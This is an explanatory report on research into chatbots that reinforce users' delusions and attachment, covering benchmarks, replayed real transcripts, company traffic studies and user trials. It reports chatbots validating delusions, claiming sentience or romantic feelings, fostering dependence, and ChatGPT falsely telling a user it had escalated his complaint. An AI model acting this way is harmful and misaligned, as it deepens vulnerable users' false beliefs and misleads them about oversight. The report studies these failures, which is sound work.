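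The conversation with Lee adds some evidence on how newer models respond to dependence, because he had also come to depend on the chatbot. GPT-5.2 told him, "I should never be the only thing holding you steady", and directed him to other people. Gemini 3 Pro described its bond with him as deeper than romance. Claude Opus 4.5 challenged the delusion, but with the full history it also scored highest of any model for warmth, at 2.80 out of 3. Nicholls and colleagues scored warmth separately from risk because warmth may help a user accept the correction or deepen his attachment.

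### Where the rankings disagree

| Test | Who plays the user | Length | Judge | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | Fixed scripts by a clinician | 12 turns | GPT-4o-mini | 8 | Claude Sonnet 4 best, Gemini 2.5 Flash worst |
| Spiral-Bench | Kimi K2 | 20 turns | GPT-5 | Several, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 | GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 20 turns | Two research assistants and GPT-5 | 2, each on website and API | GPT-5's advantage smaller on the website |
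| Sterna and colleagues | One fixed script | 30 messages | Four psychology students | 15 | Claude 4.5 models recognise the problem first, four models never do |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 16 turns | A Qwen model, checked by people | 6 | Smaller open models recognise distress but rarely act on it when the user is deluded |
| Nicholls and colleagues | A researcher, then fixed test messages | 0, 50 or 116 turns of history | Human coders | 5 | History makes some models riskier and others safer |
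| Shimgekar and colleagues | GPT-5-nano imitating Reddit users | 34 turns | Statistical classifier | 3 | Delusion-related language rises unless the chatbot sees the score |
| Kaffee and colleagues | Separate written messages | 1 message | One judge | 4 | Replies reinforce companionship far more often than they set boundaries |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first of eight models in *The Psychogenic Machine* but was among the four that never recognised the problem in Sterna and colleagues' 30-day study. The tests use different criteria: psychosis-bench gives its best score to a reply that disputes the delusion, while the stages in the 30-day study depend on whether the model treats the beliefs as a possible illness. A model could correctly tell the remote worker every day that nobody is targeting him and still remain at stage 1. The psychosis-bench user also ends by asking for help with something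 dangerous, which is easier to recognise as a warning sign than another question about algorithms.

Two studies reached opposite verdicts on Claude Haiku 4.5's tendency to suggest help early. In Aquilina and colleagues' conversations involving delusions, it suggested help in 67% of its replies at the first sign of mild distress, which counted in its favour. Sterna and colleagues called a similarly early referral premature. Haiku 4.5 was also more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, so a ranking that gave weight to empathy would place it lower, even though the two models look equally safe.

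OpenAI's models are hard to rank partly because the same name can refer to different systems. *The Psychogenic Machine* tested the standard GPT-5 in the API, which scored well. The poor mid-August results that Kirgis and colleagues reported came from the separate chat version. GPT-5.1 did poorly in the 30-day study and GPT-5.2 did well with Lee, perhaps because GPT-5.2 is a better model. GPT-5.2 Instant also did better on mental health in OpenAI's own tests. But scoring may explain some of the difference, since Nicholls and colleagues gave credit for any referral to outside support and did not require advice to stop using the chatbot.

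GPT-5 did no better than two much smaller models in the DelusionScore study, although other tests show large differences between models. The DelusionScore study scored the words of the simulated user, which was GPT-5-nano in every conversation, and that model's own tendencies may have hidden differences between the chatbots.

The rankings agree more on the extremes. Gemini models did poorly in all three studies that included them, and Claude 4.5 models resisted delusions well in all three that tested them. The newest model in the table's studies is GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so none of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4.

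All of these users are also invented. A scripted user cannot be persuaded, and a language model told to be trusting may be persuaded too easily. Either problem can distort a ranking. The test may penalise a chatbot whose gentle questions would have worked on a real person, or reward one whose blunt advice would have made a real person leave. DelusionEval, from Stanford, replays real transcripts instead of inventing a user.

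## Tests on real conversations

Some people who have come out of a delusional spiral still have the transcript. Researchers can cut it off after one of the user's messages, give it to a newer model and see how that model replies. Developers can also estimate how their models behave in current conversations, which outsiders cannot see.

### The chat logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes chat logs from 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others gave their logs through the Human Line Project. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no signs of delusion. That left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of these conversations, 81% used GPT-4o and about 12% used GPT-5.

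The team drew up 28 codes, each describing one behaviour of the user or the chatbot, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check every message for them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the human raters' majority label 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566. The kappa among the human raters themselves was 0.613. Agreement varied a lot between codes, and Gemini's kappa was only 0.08 for the code on whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities.

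By these labels, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. A typical sycophantic message rephrased and extended the user's idea and told the user that it had grand implications.

Delusion and attachment often appeared together. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked for longer.

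Several participants worried that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and wrote elaborate messages to carry its personality from one conversation to the next. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its character despite the safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations. Mehta and colleagues, who studied almost the same set of messages, found that earlier endorsements were very influential. Starting a new conversation normally removes those endorsements, but pasting in such a text brings some of them back.

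The collection contains too little output from GPT-5 to compare it with GPT-4o, so to find out whether newer models behave better, the researchers had to test them on the same conversations.

### How DelusionEval replays a conversation

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of the chatbot behaviours from the earlier study in *DelusionEval*. They cut the transcripts into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and looked for windows where a behaviour was especially frequent, preferring those that kept to one topic and made sense without the earlier conversation. Eight researchers then read the candidates and kept up to 50 for each behaviour. This left 677 conversation histories, 589 of them distinct, from 18 of the 19 people.

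A window of 20 alternating messages yields ten tests. In the third test, for example, the tested model receives the user's first three messages and the original chatbot's first two replies, then writes the next reply. A judge model scores that reply, and the researchers discard it. The fourth test uses the original chatbot's third reply instead, so the tested model's replies never affect the conversation.

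GPT-5.1 judged each reply, scoring from 0 to 10 how strongly it showed the behaviour. The researchers counted the behaviour as present above a cut-off of 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behaviour. Moore and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.566 for this method, but that is Gemini's result from the earlier study. On the 16 behaviours in DelusionEval, GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.509, although its raw accuracy was slightly higher than Gemini's. Errors of that size matter more when models differ by a few points than when they differ widely, as some do.

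### Results by model family

Four of the behaviours make up a "delusional" category: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities, and talking of awakening or emergence. When rerun on the old conversations, GPT-4o showed these behaviours in 50.3% of tests, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares the percentages for some of the individual behaviours with those for the replies in the original transcripts.

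| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Talks of awakening or emergence | Romantic interest | Stresses friendship or partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 80.6 | 50.0 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 41.1 | 21.1 | 10.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 54.2 | 10.7 | 23.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 32.6 | 53.8 | 24.2 | 30.8 |
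| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 51.8 | 31.1 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 58.2 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 85.3 | 71.9 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.4's 15.6% comes mostly from talk of awakening and emergence, which can also occur in fiction or philosophy. The model almost never endorsed a delusion outright, but it expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of the tests for that behaviour, more often than Claude Haiku 4.5. It has therefore improved more on false beliefs than on attachment.

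GPT-4o did worse than both later OpenAI models and the older GPT-4 Turbo, which showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of tests. This fits the complaint that GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic, and it means that every later model looks better when compared with GPT-4o than with GPT-4 Turbo.

Among the Claude models, the three relationship behaviours together (the two in the table, plus claiming a unique connection with the user) rose from 13.6% for Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as its predecessor when people asked for relationship advice. Both results can be true, because a model can question a user's account of his girlfriend and still call itself his partner. They suggest that training against sycophancy does not necessarily make a model less intimate. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which may have lowered its rate,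 but Haiku 4.5 also differs from Opus 4.7 in size and age.

The Gemini models did poorly, as they had in the tests with simulated users. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but expressed romantic interest just as often.

A low rate of bad behaviour doesn't always mean a model is safe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, endorsed a delusion in 9.0% of tests, a lower rate than any Claude model. But it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the tests that called for it, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A model that responds blandly to everything could get the same pattern of scores.

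Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. With GPT-5.4's reasoning set to high, delusional behaviour fell by 2.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 0.4. A model can even use its reasoning to justify such behaviour. One user, who had not said she was writing a story, wanted to travel the world telling people about her chatbot's birth. The larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B, reasoned that it must not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but could be "alive" within the story. It then declared that this was the mission it was born for.

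### The effect of a longer history

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 of the messages that preceded each window in the same conversation. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of tests, up from 30.0%.

A longer history usually contains more bad replies, and a model might just copy them. The researchers therefore controlled for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour. Every 100 additional messages still raised relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and made the model about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. They found no clear effect on sycophancy.

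Nicholls and colleagues saw the opposite with GPT-5.2 Instant, which became safer as it read more of the conversation with "Lee". The two models and tests differ in many ways. Lee's delusion was obvious by the 50th turn, and the test messages were directly about it. The real histories are more varied, and some of the extra messages may be ordinary affection or shared jokes that make the model friendlier without giving it any sign of a problem. A long history can therefore help a model recognise a delusion, but it can also draw the model into a relationship.

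### Why every rerun looks better

Every model showed fewer harmful behaviours than the original transcripts, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the replies in them. GPT-4o's delusional behaviour appeared to fall from 86.2% to 50.3%, although OpenAI had done nothing to improve it in between.

Much of this drop comes from choosing conversations in which the original replies were bad, the same bias that can inflate progress on OpenAI's benchmarks. The rerun of GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4 than the original transcripts. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is 69% lower than the rerun's 50.3%. It is 82% lower than the rate in the original transcripts, but the extra 13 points are largely an effect of the selection. The gap between the two reruns is 34.7 percentage points (confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

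Moore and colleagues give another possible reason why GPT-4o did better in the rerun. The people in the transcripts used a product that may have had a system prompt, stored memories of earlier chats and a different snapshot of the model, none of which the replay reproduces. If those features made the original replies worse, the test understates how badly models behave in real use.

Other features of the test may make new models look worse than they are. Each model has to continue from another model's flattery, but a model that never flatters users into a spiral might never reach such a conversation. Anthropic's prefill test has the same problem. As in other fixed tests, the user's messages also don't change in response to a good reply, so someone who might have calmed down after GPT-5.4's third reply is still excited in the fourth test.

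The number of participants is also small. One supplied 99 windows and another only 3, and the tests on facilitating violence come from just four people. Removing each participant in turn did not change the direction of the main comparisons between models. The researchers also warn that their anonymisation replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles, which could help a model detect that it was being tested.

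### What OpenAI estimates from live traffic

Replay shows how models handle conversations that went wrong for 18 people. Measuring how often ChatGPT now fails its users requires searching current conversations, which only OpenAI can do at scale.

OpenAI estimated that after its October 2025 update, replies that fell short of the behavior set out in its taxonomies were 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations in recent traffic, and about 80% less common in those involving emotional reliance. Both figures compare the new model with the 15 August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated how many people have such conversations.

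| Subject | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The groups overlap, so the two figures cannot be added together. They are also based on signs in what people typed, such as signs of mania, rather than on diagnoses.

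Unlike every other test of the update, the live estimates use real, current conversations, so they don't depend on guesses about what a deluded user might write. But OpenAI published only the relative change in undesired replies. It did not give the rate before or after the update, the sample size or the margin of error, or say how it graded the replies.

OpenAI attributes the improvement to the update, but other things changed at about the same time. For example, it had begun testing its router in September, and some users may have changed how they wrote to ChatGPT. An A/B test would have controlled for such changes, but OpenAI does not say whether it ran one for this update. When it ran one for GPT-5.1, some of the live results contradicted the benchmarks.

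### Finding 700 people in a million

The harder problem is finding the right conversations. Suppose 0.07% of users, or 700 in every million, really do show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A hypothetical detector identifies 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity).

The detector finds 90% of the 700, or 630 people. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. Only 39% of the 1,629 people it flags belong in the group. The table shows how much this percentage depends on specificity.

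| Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

At 99.9% specificity, counting the detector's flags would give an estimate of 0.16% of users, more than twice the true figure. The detector would flag 0.1% of users even if nobody had any symptoms. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% therefore implies either a detector with very few false alarms or a correction for them, but OpenAI does not describe the accuracy of its method. It warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

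False alarms can also make the reported improvement smaller than the true one. Suppose the update cut undesired replies from 20% to 7% among the 630 people correctly flagged, a fall of 65%. Suppose also that the grader wrongly marked 2% of replies to the other 999 as undesired, both before and after the update. With one reply per person, the total marked as undesired would fall from 146 to 64, or by only 56%.

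Missed cases could instead make ChatGPT's progress look greater than it was. The detector and the chatbot are both most likely to miss a delusion when the user's grand theory sounds like ordinary physics. If ChatGPT improved mainly in the obvious cases, the count would include those cases but leave out many where it improved less.

### The demands for fuller data

Mental health professionals told the *New York Times* that OpenAI may be understating the risk, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They pointed to people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population. This is consistent with OpenAI's 0.07%, because most of these people will not show signs of an emergency in any given week. A validating chatbot could therefore harm far more people than are visibly in crisis.

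A weekly figure is also a poor guide to how many users are affected over a year. In a stable group of users, the yearly share could range from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 3.6% (52 × 0.07), if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow that range using its own records.

With Allan Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts, which are more than a million words long, for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). In his analysis, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The tools could therefore recognise the problem in this case, but OpenAI may not have been running them on the conversation at the time.

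Adler also found that Brooks had tried to report the harm through the chat itself. ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation inside OpenAI for review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Adler calls these false promises. They gave Brooks reason to think he had already complained to OpenAI, so a company that relied on users' complaints would have missed his.

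According to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, Adler argued in a *New York Times* essay that OpenAI was not doing enough about these risks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* calls on companies to share anonymised records of harmful incidents with independent researchers and public health authorities. It recommends including borderline cases, because they could reveal early warning signs. It also recommends that companies publish their safety experiments whatever the results. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the lack of knowledge largely on the companies' deliberate opacity.

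OpenAI could release the counts, error rates and sample sizes behind its percentages without exposing anyone's conversation. Releasing the conversations themselves is harder, because they can contain identifying details. The Stanford team had to check its excerpts for these by hand, and judged that it could not do so reliably for the longer histories.

OpenAI has since published some absolute rates, such as its pre-release estimates for GPT-5.4. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, described a new OpenAI benchmark developed with input from more than 80 licensed experts. The benchmark checks whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help, and it also covers everyday talk about stress and relationships. The article includes no new estimate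 of how often ChatGPT fails in live conversations.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's fuller account of its own traffic, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales from none to severe. The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations without viewing individual users' messages.

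One scale measures "reality distortion potential", the chance that a conversation will leave the user with false beliefs. A conversation counts as severe if Claude confirms a delusional belief or supplies invented information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones.

Comparing this figure with OpenAI's nearly identical 0.07% can't show which company's chatbot is safer, because the two measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, however well ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude replied badly, whether or not the user was ill.

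In the conversations rated moderate or severe, distortion came most often from sycophantic validation. Unjustified precision about unknowable things came second, and invention was rare. In one group of summaries, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude called ordinary events a "SMOKING GUN" and rarely suggested professional help. In another group, Claude affirmed users' claims to be prophets or gods. Most users sought this validation and built on it, and in most conversations the distortion grew over time. This pattern matches the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed, and it appeared in ordinary traffic rather than in volunteers' logs or a simulation.

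Distortions were most often about what another person thought or felt. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle also had the highest potential for harm, with about 8% rated at least moderate on one of the scales for distorted beliefs, values or actions. The rate was below 1% for software development, the largest use of Claude. Anthropic's later study of personal guidance found the same weakness in conversations about relationships.

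The researchers also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or confronting a supposed conspirator. They found them in 0.048% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people may act on a belief without telling Claude.

About 3,850 conversations (roughly 0.26% of the total) showed at least moderate reliance on Claude. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first. Most of the reliant users had some support from other people, but about a quarter had lost or rejected it. A similar number of conversations showed emotional attachment, most often to Claude as a therapist or romantic partner. Single conversations cannot show whether Claude caused the isolation or whether users turned to Claude because they were already isolated.

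Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a "severe" rating counts as a match even if a person chose "moderate". The 0.076% figure depends on the boundary between those two levels. The screening step also missed about 10% of the relevant conversations. The researchers say the study gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

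### The trend over time, and what users liked

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

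The researchers do not attribute the increase to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, partly because it continued over several months instead of appearing at once. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain it either, since the rates also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given users fewer technical failures to complain about, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of the rated sample.

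Signs of actual harm rose during the summer and fell towards the end of the year. Anthropic had introduced its instruction on mania and psychosis by the end of July, and its 4.5 models followed in the autumn. The rated sample changes for too many reasons to show whether either one caused the decline.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion. Conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief also scored above average, since people who don't know they've been misled have no reason to press thumbs-down. Users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values gave ratings well below average, often because they already regretted it. These ratings are direct evidence of the danger in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings, although the users in this study rated whole conversations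 and never saw an alternative reply.

Sharma and colleagues then checked whether a reward model used in training has the same bias. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, sampled 32 replies to each from Sonnet 4.5 and used a standard reward model to select among them. The selected replies were harmful about as often as randomly picked ones. The reward model, which Anthropic trains to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not favour the harmful ones as users seemed to, but training with it would not have removed them either.

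### Three measures of one update

No single test of OpenAI's October 2025 update used both real conversations and expert judges. OpenAI reported three kinds of results, described here with the conditions behind each.

| | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-4o | GPT-5, 15 August |
| Conversations | Over 1,000 difficult ones per subject | Difficult ones (n = 677 and 507) | Recent real use, number not given |
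| Judge | A language model | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Not stated |
| Fall in undesired replies, mental health | About 90% | 39% | 65% |
| Fall in undesired replies, emotional reliance | About 95% | 42% | About 80% |

Every measure showed an improvement, and on each one it was at least as large for emotional reliance as for mental health. The size of the improvement varied widely between measures. Averaging the mental health figures would give about 65%, which happens to match the live estimate but would not describe any actual set of conversations.

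The different baselines alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the clinicians compared the update with the weaker GPT-4o and still found the smallest fall.

The mix of conversations matters because an update rarely fixes every kind of failure equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the update removed 95% of blatant failures, such as telling a user that he is a prophet, but only 40% of subtle ones, such as asking an eager question about his mission. The overall fall then depends on how many of the old failures were blatant:

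- If 90% were blatant, the fall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 90%.
- If half were blatant, it is about 68%.
- If 10% were blatant, it is about 46%.

The same update could therefore produce three results that differ almost as much as OpenAI's. Each would be correct for the conversations tested, but converting one into another would require the failure rate for every type of conversation, which OpenAI has not published.

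The evaluations also use different standards. A reply passes the automated test if it contains no forbidden content, while the live estimate requires full compliance with the taxonomies, which is stricter if OpenAI applied it as worded. Clinicians applied their own views of good care.

The three results are not independent confirmations either, because OpenAI's taxonomies guided both the training and two of the measures, and the third measure relied on OpenAI's own network of clinicians. To put the results on one scale, OpenAI could have GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-5 reply to a random sample of the live conversations. The judge model and clinicians who had no part in the training could then grade all the replies.

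## Effects on users, and the costs of pushing back

OpenAI judged its October 2025 update by counting undesired replies. In its account of the update, the company did not report whether people in a delusional spiral recovered sooner, saw a doctor or went back to their friends. A better reply may well help, but a deluded user can ignore it, argue with it or take the same belief to another company's chatbot.

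Severe outcomes are rare, so a study would have to be very large to detect whether safer training reduces them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 users needs hospital treatment after a spiral each year, and that safer training halves this risk. A trial would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could compare groups of that size by releasing a new model to some users before others, but it would also need hospital records and the users' consent to see them.

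Academic trials are far smaller and measure more common effects, such as attachment and loneliness, mostly in people who are well. Two assigned people at random to chatbots that differed in how affectionate or flattering they were. These trials test whether the kind of behaviour that developers have tried to reduce affects ordinary users, but neither compares ChatGPT's users before and after OpenAI changed its training.

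### A month with an affectionate chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which joke, claim feelings and experiences of their own, and show a personal interest in the user. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, a publicly available model, and found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with this behaviour. They then added a multiple of that pattern, v, to the model's activity, h, as it wrote:

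h′ = h + λv

At λ = 1 the model's behavior was strongly relationship-seeking, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it was normal. Adjusting λ let the researchers vary this behavior in small steps, and participants could not easily undo the setting by asking the chatbot to act differently.

A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The table gives the difference between the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) and the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial.

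| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

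The affectionate versions made people more attached but left their emotional and social health unchanged. Their lead in engagement over the cold versions also shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because their appeal wore off and partly because people slowly grew to like the cold ones more. A developer that asks users which reply they prefer after one conversation will therefore overestimate how much they want affection in the long run.

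Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same month. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. About 23% of participants showed that pattern. They estimate that the pattern appears in one extra person for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When they compared affectionate chats on personal topics with cold chats on politics, the estimate was one for every 11.

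Participants' belief that AI is conscious rose after a month of chats but not after a single chat, and most still thought that AI was not conscious. This rise may be relevant to delusional spirals, since chatbots claimed or implied sentience in about a fifth of their messages in the logs of 19 harmed users.

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot's affection seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same behaviour and found that the median 2025 model corresponded to about λ = 0.28. If the same curve applies to those models, making them a little more affectionate would increase attachment.

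After a month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had just one conversation, so Kirk and colleagues think a missed benefit is more likely than direct harm. The comparison with the one-conversation group is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

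Feeling sad when a chat ends is much milder than emotional reliance as OpenAI defines it, which involves harm to the rest of a person's life. The participants were also ordinary adults who had short, scheduled conversations, while the people in the reported cases often talked to a chatbot for hours.

### Flattering advice and other relationships

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied how a chatbot's sycophancy affects people's other relationships. They gave one version of GPT-4o three sets of instructions. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

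In the main study, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of these chatbots or used no chatbot. For the conversations, they chose from topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot. The difference is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the sycophantic group would fall below the neutral group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much time they spent with other people.

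The sycophantic chatbot also came closer to matching friends and family as a source of advice. People generally felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but the gap was 0.56 points with the neutral version and only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that friends come to seem less satisfying by comparison. Their statistics fit that explanation, but people reported both feelings themselves, so something else could have influenced both.

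A separate study suggests how this could isolate someone. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their problem, and felt slightly less need to discuss it further. If the same effects kept someone from telling friends about a strange theory, the friends couldn't question it.

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues, who cite that experiment, looked for a similar effect in another 1,099 people, but the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral chatbot did. The result may depend on the comparison, because a sycophantic chatbot should differ more from one that questions the user than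 from a neutral one.

When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and a developer that trains its model to disagree risks losing some users.

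Emotional well-being over the three weeks was similar with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, so disagreement did not seem to make people feel worse. Ibrahim and colleagues say this is consistent with other studies of similar length, including the trial by Kirk and colleagues and a 2025 study of ChatGPT by researchers from OpenAI and MIT. These findings don't show how a person in a manic state would react to being challenged.

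### Whether a warm model has to be less accurate

Developers want a model that can comfort a frightened man and still tell him that nobody is reading his thoughts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be warm makes it worse at telling the truth.

The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. GPT-4o's instructions, which the preprint reproduces, were to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend, offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings, but keep every fact unchanged. The study then trained five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common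 misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| No added context | 7.4 percentage points |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model kindly corrects him, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees with him. On plain questions, the warm models made an average of 7 more errors per 100 than the original models. This is a substantial increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 percentage points.

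Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Those models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model. The loss therefore seems to come from the warm style rather than from general damage. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

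*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. Shi and colleagues trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. On many tests, training on the original replies lowered scores as much as training on the warm ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's score for resisting common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 in both cases. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between the long, casual chats used in training and the short factual questions used in the tests.

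Both results can be right. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, which may have changed their models enough to hide the effect of tone. They also tested misconceptions with multiple-choice questions, which give a model less opportunity to soften a correction than a written reply does. Their sycophancy test was so hard that the models resisted the user's opinion in fewer than 7% of cases even before training, so any decline caused by warmth would have been hard to detect.

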